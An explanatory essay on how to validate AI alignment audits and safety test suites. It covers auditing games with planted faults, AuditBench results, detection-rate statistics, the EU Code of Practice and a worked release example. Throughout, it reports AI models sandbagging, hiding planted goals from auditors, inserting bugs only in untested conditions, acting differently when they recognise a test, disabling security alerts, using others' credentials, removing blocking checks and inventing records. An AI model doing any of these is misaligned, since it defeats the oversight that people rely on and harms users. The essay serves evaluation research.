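The blue team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. A developer that only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging.

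Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an audit that failed to detect a model organism that inserted bugs into code. The model organism did this only under conditions of use that the audit didn't create. Anthropic had chosen the behaviour because it would be hard to find by auditing, so this one miss is weak evidence of how often an audit misses a typical fault. But it does prove that a model can pass this audit and still misbehave under conditions that Anthropic considers plausible in real use. The company's monitoring, which checks records of what models do at work, caught the behaviour.

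### AuditBench

Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can start fresh any number of times. Their investigator agent solved the original hidden-objective game in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings.

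Another of their agents writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher names in advance. Its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. This is easier than a real audit, in which nobody knows what to look for. A third agent searches without being told the fault. It found the seven out of ten in the table, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

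AuditBench extends this approach to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in four versions each of the same open model. There was one version for each combination of two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit it. An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten to be right.

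The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best extra tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had made the models. The success rate averaged over all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest versions and 22.2% for the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same. On the hardest versions, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

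Giving the agent more evidence sometimes made it do worse. When it could read summaries of Petri's transcripts, its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. It got better at finding a model that defers to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but worse at finding one that withholds information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and many pursued ideas that came from Petri. In another case, the summaries clearly described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic, but the agents mistook this for sycophancy. An evaluator therefore can't calculate an audit's detection rate by adding up what each tool detects separately.

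AuditBench is better for comparing tools than for estimating how well a developer's audit works. The investigator was a small model working alone, and a team of people with a stronger model should do better. All 56 models have a planted fault, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. An agent with ten guesses can also succeed when nine are wrong, whereas a real audit that raised ten suspicions about every model would be of little use.

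### How precisely a game fixes the detection rate

If an evaluation finds nine of ten planted faults, its estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 99.7%. An evaluation with a true rate of 55% would still find at least nine of the ten about one time in forty, and one with a true rate of 99.7% would miss at least one about as often.

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely a model that passes is to have a fault. If the prior probability of a fault is 5% and the false-alarm rate is 10%, the probability after a pass is 2.5% at the bottom of the interval and 0.02% at the top. These differ by a factor of more than 100, and we can't tell from the exercise which is closer to the truth.

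| Faults found | Detection rate (95% interval) | Fault probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29–100% | 0–4.0% |
| 9 of 10 | 55–99.7% | 0.02–2.5% |
| 15 of 19 | 54–94% | 0.35–2.6% |
| 90 of 100 | 82–95% | 0.3–1.0% |

To get a single figure, one can average over the possible detection rates. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before the exercise, and the evaluation caught nine of ten planted faults, its chance of catching the next one is 10/12, or 83%. After a clean result, the probability that the model has a fault is then about 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is above 95%, an evaluation would have to find 59 out of 59 planted faults.

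The false-alarm rate is just as uncertain. In the saboteur game, neither of two sound models was flagged, but the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 84%. This uncertainty matters little when the result is clean. With a detection rate of 90%, increasing the false-alarm rate from 10% to 50% raises the probability of a fault after a clean result only from 0.6% to 1.0%.

Repeated tests of the same fault shouldn't be counted as tests of different faults. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool 896 times, but on only 14 behaviours, so the results are much better evidence about those 14 than about other behaviours. Similarly, the three successful teams in the first game all found the same fault.

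### Pan's argument and Anthropic's grounds for confidence

Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, argued in July 2026 that confidence in a clean alignment assessment depends on a detection rate that developers have not established well. Anthropic's record supports her argument. A footnote to its risk update describes four exercises before the one with the missed model: the original game, the ten planted behaviours, four models with faults from realistic training and the three saboteurs. (The main text counts four exercises in all, which conflicts with the footnote.) The audits found 15 of the 19 faulty models, counting each model once, as shown in the third row of the table above.

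Even that interval is too narrow, because it assumes that the 19 faults were similar and were audited in the same way. The ten behaviours came from instructions in a prompt, not from training, and an agent looked for them without human help. Anthropic says that it extensively optimised only the model in the original game to be hard to catch. Nobody knows what mixture of easy and hard faults a future model might have.

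Anthropic bases its confidence on more than the audit. It has "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview has no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk, and it rates the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. Its reasons, published before Pan made her argument, answer part of it.

Some of the evidence concerns the prior probability that the model is misaligned. If earlier Claude models had been pursuing harmful goals, Anthropic would expect to have seen signs after release, and it hasn't seen any. It also checks training tasks for incentives to misbehave and monitors training. When its researchers tried to create misaligned models, small changes to its normal training didn't readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment. If these arguments justify a prior of 1% instead of 5%, a clean result at a 90% detection rate lowers the probability of misalignment to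 about 0.1% instead of 0.6%. But Anthropic gives the track record less weight than before because Mythos Preview is a larger advance than previous releases. Its attempts to create misaligned models also used a much weaker model, and it knows that its checks missed some bad training tasks.

Other evidence suggests that the audit could detect a harmful goal. Anthropic gave models a password and told them never to reveal it, and no recent model kept it secret reliably through long conversations with an investigator. A model that can't keep a password secret would probably struggle to hide a harmful goal throughout an audit. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping a secret written in the prompt may be harder than keeping one learned in training, and that the model might have failed on purpose. The audit also uses real work that the model did inside the company, which the model has no reason to think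 is a test.

Anthropic points out that this is better evidence about a model that is misaligned everywhere than about one that misbehaves only in rare situations. The missed model organism was of the second kind. Anthropic answers that nobody in the company was then using models in the way that triggered the fault, so a similar fault in Mythos Preview would do no harm until usage changed. That is reasonable for the company's current internal use, but adding a new tool could change usage suddenly.

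Finally, monitoring may catch what an audit misses, as it did in the exercise. If an audit and a monitor each miss 20% of faults independently, together they miss 4%, but if they miss the same ones, they still miss 20%. When Anthropic inserted five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise into a day's traffic, the monitoring pipeline brought four to researchers' attention, which is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from 28% to 99.5%. In a separate exercise, the monitor caught almost none of the attempts that used a METR staff member's best strategy. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to discover such weaknesses unaided. Monitoring also works only once the model is in use, so it can limit the damage from a fault but can't reveal the fault beforehand.

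### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal activity, while a fault that develops over a whole training run may be more diffuse. The AuditBench models whose faults were easiest to find had learned them from documents describing the behaviour, and models rarely acquire real faults that way. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs sometimes wrote down their intention to do harm, but the researchers suspect they did so only because of how they were trained.

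A red team can also make a fault harder to find than one that arises by accident. Taylor and colleagues trained underperformance directly into their models, so auditors couldn't catch them reasoning about it. They consider this a fair imitation of what a malicious developer might do, but think that a model that decided on its own to underperform might reveal this in its reasoning. It might also adapt to the auditors' methods, which would make it harder to catch.

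The four models with faults from realistic training are probably the most lifelike. Anthropic produced them with variants of its own training process. Its automated audit rated all four as less aligned than matched models, and a brief manual review found serious deception in each. The review also found milder problems in all four matched models, caused by the way Anthropic had trained them, so it is unclear how many false alarms a blind auditor would have raised.

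Real incidents can also test an evaluation, without any planted problems. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It had reported milder forms of both behaviors before release, but its auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". That audit would have counted as a success in a game that records only whether auditors found a fault, so auditors should also have to estimate how severe a planted fault is.

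The company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted systems. When it built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. A handful of runs would have revealed this behavior if anyone had thought of the scenario. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did the same in about 30% of runs. In the replications, models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the rate on real systems could be different.

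### Varied faults and independent teams

People who design an audit and then plant faults to test it are likely to overlook the same scenarios both times. Suppose an audit finds 90% of the kinds of fault its designers think of and 30% of all other kinds. If real faults are split evenly between the two, the true detection rate is 60%, and a clean result leaves a 2.3% probability of a fault, compared with 0.6% if the detection rate were 90%. Planting another hundred faults of the familiar kinds would make the 90% estimate more precise, but it would not reveal the lower detection rate for other faults.

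A red team that wants the auditors to fail should find more of these gaps. Taylor and colleagues first ran a practice game in which the red team made little effort, and simple methods mostly worked, though they missed one sandbagger. The same methods failed once the red team tried to win. The researchers say they can't estimate detection rates from ten models and one blue team. The designs of this game and Anthropic's saboteur game also differ too much to attribute the difference in results to independence alone.

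Outsiders have already tested parts of this process. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those the company already knew about. METR also has an agreement to investigate the cybersecurity incidents, initially for eight weeks. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their alignment tests on each other's public models. Neither had planted faults for the other to find, so the exchange couldn't measure detection rates. Two companies willing to do this could also swap a few model organisms with planted faults.

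Independent teams would also need to keep some planted faults secret. Bricken and colleagues used the original game both to develop their investigator agent and to test it, and they warn that its success rate there may be unrepresentative. Sheshadri and colleagues have published their 56 models, so any developer can now use them to improve its audit. The more a developer does this, the less reliably the audit's score on those models will indicate how well it can find unfamiliar faults.

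## Checking a suite before its scores are relied on

An auditing game estimates how often an evaluation catches a planted fault. A developer or buyer needs to know several other things before acting on a suite's scores, and most of them take less work to find out. The order of the checks matters because a suite that fails an early one may not be worth checking further.

### Validation as an argument

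*An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) offers a way to decide which checks a test needs. Kane thought that educational testers had plenty of guidance on how to collect each kind of evidence but little on which kind to collect, so they tended to collect whatever was easiest, without knowing whether it was the evidence they needed.

Kane's remedy is to write out all the reasoning that leads from a score to a decision, which he calls the interpretive argument. The validity argument then gives the evidence for each assumption in it. His example is a college that uses an algebra test to place students in either calculus or a remedial course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra, and that the cutoff score separates students who are ready from those who aren't. It also assumes, usually without saying so, that the remedial course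 works. If it doesn't, there is no reason to send weak students there, even if the test is accurate.

A developer that delays a model because of a bad safety score makes a hidden assumption that it can fix the problem during the delay. Kane thinks flaws are more likely to be in the assumptions than in the logic, and recommends testing the most doubtful assumptions first. If a refusal benchmark has given the same score four times, a fifth run will add very little, so it would be better to check whether real users phrase their requests the way the benchmark's prompts do.

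Kane's argument includes the decision based on a score, and some psychologists object to that. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that evidence for what a score means and evidence for how people should use it are separate. This distinction is useful for release decisions because a suite may measure a model's recklessness accurately, yet delaying the release may still be the wrong response if its drawbacks outweigh the harm it prevents.

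### Fixed tests, observation and auditing agents

Different assumptions call for different evidence. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI describes three kinds that it collects.

Fixed tests give every model the same tasks and criteria, so they can show whether a known problem has got better or worse from one model to the next. The tests for GPT-6.2 check, among other things, whether agents get round explicit restrictions, hide obstacles from users or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Fixed tests can't reveal a problem that nobody has written a task for.

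Observation during training and real use covers a much wider range of tasks than a test suite does, and can reveal failures that test designers are unlikely to think of. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include security notifications and disabled the alerts. But observation is a poor way to compare models, because the users and tasks change along with the model. Monitors also miss some misbehaviour, and safeguards that block an action hide what the model would have done next. Much of OpenAI's evidence comes from its own researchers, whose work may differ from that of other users.

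Auditing agents are models that search for failures by changing a task, watching the response and trying again. OpenAI's agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost ones. Like any red-teaming search, this method can't show how common a failure is. When a finding exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI confirms the finding and writes a new test that it can use to compare models. It has not yet published enough results to show how many failures the agents miss.

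### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Union's Code of Practice calls for some of the same evidence from developers. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is voluntary, but signatories can show that they comply with the AI Act by following it. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

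That chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which its drafters expected to mean about 5 to 15 companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. It requires the evaluations in a full risk assessment to have three qualities:

| Quality | What it means in the Code | Examples of how to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results are as accurate as possible within the test itself | Large enough samples, repeated runs, keeping test items out of training data |
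| External validity | Results are well enough calibrated to stand in for behaviour outside the test | Documenting how the test differs from real conditions, and how varied it is |
| Reproducibility | Others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | Independent replication, giving data and code to the EU's AI Office |

Signatories must also state the conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold, and monitor the model after release. They must update their report to the AI Office if new developments seriously undermine the external validity of their tests. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for an evaluation, for most risks and methods. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find qualified evaluators.

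Under the Code, documentation is one way to show external validity, so a developer might comply with the requirement by describing how its test differs from real use without measuring how much the difference matters. The chapter does not require a detection rate or a forecast that the developer later checks. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), published two months before the Code, lists practices that may promote the same three qualities, grouped by stage from design to documentation.

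### When a test is worth running

Kane remarks that if a test's scores are relevant to no decision, it isn't clear why anyone would give it. Decision theory quantifies this relevance as the value of information, which is the expected loss from the best choice made without the test minus the expected loss when the choice can be made after seeing the result.

Suppose a company is about to release a new version of an office assistant, an agent with access to customers' email and files. The company thinks there is a 10% chance that the new version too often takes irreversible steps without permission. Releasing it with this fault would cost $50 million in compensation and lost customers. A two-month delay would cost $8 million and let the company fix the fault if it exists.

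Without a test, releasing carries a 10% chance of a fault that would cost $50 million. Its expected cost is therefore $5 million, which is less than the $8 million cost of delaying. Delaying is better only if the probability of a fault exceeds 8/50, or 16%.

Suppose the company also runs a test that flags 80% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones. The test flags a model 17% of the time. A flagged model has a 47% chance of being faulty, so the company delays its release. Otherwise it releases the model, with a 2% overall chance that the model is faulty and the test missed it. The expected cost is 0.17 × $8 million + 0.02 × $50 million, or $2.36 million. The test is therefore worth about $2.6 million, before subtracting the cost of running it.

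| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Fault probability before the test | After a flag | Choice after a flag | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 47% | Delay | $2.6 million |
| 100% | 0% | 10% | 100% | Delay | $4.2 million |
| 60% | 40% | 10% | 14% | Release | $0 |
| 80% | 10% | 1% | 7% | Release | $0 |

The test in the third row provides information, since a flag raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 14%. But 14% is still below the 16% threshold, so the company releases the model whatever the result. The last row has the same test as the first, but the test is worthless there because the company was already confident enough to release the model despite a flag.

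Even a very precise test has no value for a decision that its result could not change. If a company will accept any failure rate below 2% and already knows that the rate is between 0.1% and 0.3%, testing a million more items won't help it decide. The more precise estimate might still help a buyer choose between two models.

A test is also worthless for a release decision if the company will release the model whatever the result. The same applies to decisions during training. OpenAI says it uses signs of misalignment when deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a training run. Collecting these signs helps with that decision only if some of them would lead the company to modify or pause the run.

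### The procedure

| Step | What it needs | What counts as failure | Who can do it without private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the decision | One sentence naming the model, the harm and the conditions of use, plus the available options | Nobody can say what observation would prove the claim false | Anyone |
| 2. Fix the result that would change the decision | The cost of each option, and a limit written down before testing | Every possible result leads to the same choice | Developers, regulators and buyers, each for their own decision |
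| 3. Check coverage | A list of ways the harm can happen, from incident reports and people who know the work | The claim includes a likely route to harm that no item tests | Anyone who can read the items |
| 4. Check the grading | Several hundred replies, with labels from people who can't see the grader's verdicts | The grader's errors are large compared with the limit | Anyone who has the replies |
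| 5. Pilot on many models | Item-by-item results from dozens of models by different developers | Most of the models are close relatives | Anyone who can pay to run public models |
| 6. Remove uninformative items | The pilot results | The shorter suite ranks held-out models differently | Anyone with the pilot results |
| 7. Measure redundancy | A record of which items share a template | Too few independent items remain to test the limit | Anyone with the items and pilot results |
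| 8. Control for capability | Capability scores, and a different measure of the same harm | The suite adds nothing to what capability already predicts | Anyone with the pilot results |
| 9. Run planted faults | Faulty copies of a model, and sound copies with similar training | A flag might not justify changing the decision | Outsiders, using open models |
| 10. Check for test recognition | Matched items with and without signs of a test | The difference is large enough to cross the limit | Outsiders, by comparing replies |
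| 11. Record forecasts before release | A dated file with predicted rates and ranges | The range is so wide that no likely outcome could contradict it | Anyone |
| 12. Compare them with use | A sample of real sessions, with people checking the grader | The real rate is outside the range, or assuming no change clearly does better | Outsiders only if users donate sessions |
| 13. Set a date for revalidation | A list of changes that would cancel the results | People still cite the scores after the date or after such a change | Anyone |

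An outsider can therefore do most of the work, but step 12 usually depends on the developer.

### A suite of 2,000 items, before release

The company with the office assistant has a suite of 2,000 tasks. In each one, the quickest way to finish is an irreversible step that the user hasn't authorised, such as deleting old records. The results that follow are invented.

The company first drafts the claim that the assistant "respects its users' authority". Respect for authority is a construct, which can't be observed directly, so the company settles for a claim about something that can, which Salaudeen and colleagues call a criterion. It claims that the new version takes the unauthorised step in at most 2% of situations like these. The company will release the model if the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is below 2%, and delay it otherwise.

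**Coverage.** Four office managers list twelve ways an assistant could do lasting damage, and the suite covers nine. It has no tasks about paying invoices, taking instructions from another company's agent or changing who can open a file. The company excludes all three from the claim and switches those features off for the launch. The managers also find 60 tasks in which the user had authorised the step, and removing these leaves 1,940 tasks.

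A grading program reads the activity log and marks a failure if the assistant took the forbidden step. People reread 400 safe transcripts and find that the program wrongly failed 12 of them because it counted moving a file to the recycle bin as deleting it. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, even a perfect model would exceed the 2% limit. After a correction, the program makes no mistakes on 400 new safe transcripts, so by the rule of three its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.75%. People will still read every failure before the company counts it.

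In a pilot, the company runs the tasks on 60 models. The 116,400 runs cost 40 cents each, or about $47,000 in total. Sixty models are too few to estimate accurately how well each task distinguishes between models, so the company only sorts the tasks into broad groups. Every model passes 1,116 of the tasks, every model fails four, and the other 820 have mixed results.

**Item removal.** For quick checks during training, the company keeps the 820 items and the four that every model failed. For the release decision it runs all 1,940, because dropping easy items changes the failure rate. Fifteen failures are 0.8% of the full suite but 1.8% of the short one.

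The suite's 1,940 tasks are partly redundant because they come from 130 templates, with about 15 variants of each. Responses to tasks from the same template have a correlation of 0.25, so the suite provides about as much information as 431 independent tasks. The new version can fail at most 15 tasks if the upper bound on its failure rate is to stay below 2%. If the company had treated the tasks as independent, it would have allowed 28 failures.

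To check whether the suite measures more than capability, testers play impatient customers in long sessions with 20 of the pilot models. The models' suite scores correlate at 0.6 with how safely they behave in these sessions, and at 0.51 after controlling for capability (95% interval about 0.1 to 0.8). The suite therefore probably adds some information about safety beyond a capability score, but it could be very little.

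To test the suite on planted faults, the company trains 12 copies of an open model to take unauthorised steps and gives 12 others harmless training. The suite flags ten of the faulty copies and one of the others. With so few copies, the detection rate could be as low as 52% and the false-alarm rate as high as 38%. If both rates were that bad, a flag would raise the probability of a fault from 10% to only 13%, which doesn't justify a delay, so the suite fails this step.

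Sound copies are easier to make than convincing faulty ones, so the company trains 28 more, and the suite flags two. That makes three false alarms in 40 sound copies, so the false-alarm rate is unlikely to exceed 20%. Even at the unfavorable ends of both intervals, a flag now raises the probability to 22%, and the suite is worth about $0.7 million, compared with about $3 million at the observed rates. Training and testing the 52 copies costs $260,000, so the work is worth its cost, provided that real faults are about as easy to detect as planted ones.

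To check whether the new version behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the company rebuilds the 100 hardest tasks from real office files and runs the new version 20 times on each task in both forms. The new version fails 4% of the time on the original tasks and 6% on the realistic ones. If the same ratio holds across the suite, the real failure rate is 1.5 times the measured one, and the maximum number of tasks the new version can fail drops from 15 to seven. None of the planted-fault copies had between eight and 15 failures, so the detection and false-alarm rates don't change.

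The new version fails six of the 1,940 tasks, and the company releases it.

### The same suite after release

Six failures are 0.31% of the tasks, or 0.46% after correcting for test recognition. In records from the previous version, situations of this kind came up in about one real task in 50. Before the release, the company therefore forecast 0.9 failures per 10,000 real tasks, with a range of 0.3 to 2.7. The previous version's rate was 2.5 per 10,000.

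In the first month, the company examines 60,000 tasks from customers who agreed to this and confirms 11 failures, or 1.8 per 10,000. This is within the forecast range. The rate fell, as predicted, but by much less than the suite suggested, which fits a warning from Yu and colleagues that halving a toxicity score need not halve the actual harm.

The forecast was too low by a factor of 2, while assuming no change would have been too high by a factor of 1.4. The 95% interval for the real rate, 0.9 to 3.3, includes both predictions, so one release can't show which method forecasts better. The limit held up well, with 11 failures in about 1,200 relevant situations, a rate of 0.9% with an upper bound of about 1.5%.

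### Few models, leaked items and results that expire

The company may not be able to test sixty pilot models, because an agent task can cost far more than 40 cents and a new kind of agent may have only a handful of competitors. With ten models, it could still check coverage and grading and run planted faults, but its estimates of redundancy and of the link with capability would be close to guesses.

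Piloting on more models also exposes the tasks to more developers, since every task sent to another developer's model passes through that developer's servers. Signatories to the Code of Practice promise not to train on the test runs of independent outside evaluators without permission, but an ordinary customer may not have that protection. The company can keep some tasks away from outside models and compare scores on the two sets later, but it will then have no pilot results for the tasks it kept back.

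Repeating the checks is the greatest cost. OpenAI warns that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. In this example, the company can reuse the list of ways to do damage and most of the grading work for a new model. It will have to redo the correction for test recognition, which applies to only one version of the assistant. It may also have to measure the detection rate again, since a fault in a more capable model could be harder to find. If the company releases three versions a year and repeats the planted-fault step each time, that step alone will cost $780,000 a year.

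The Code requires signatories to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The company will repeat the checks on its suite at the same interval, and also before it releases a new version or switches on any of the three excluded features.

Until then, the suite supports the claim that this version of the assistant, with those features off, takes an unauthorised irreversible step in at most 2% of the situations the tasks represent. This doesn't show that the assistant is safe to trust with a customer's files. The tasks include no attacker who plants instructions in an email, and the 2% figure covers only irreversible steps. The assistant could still do serious damage by quietly changing a figure in a spreadsheet, which anyone could reverse if they noticed.
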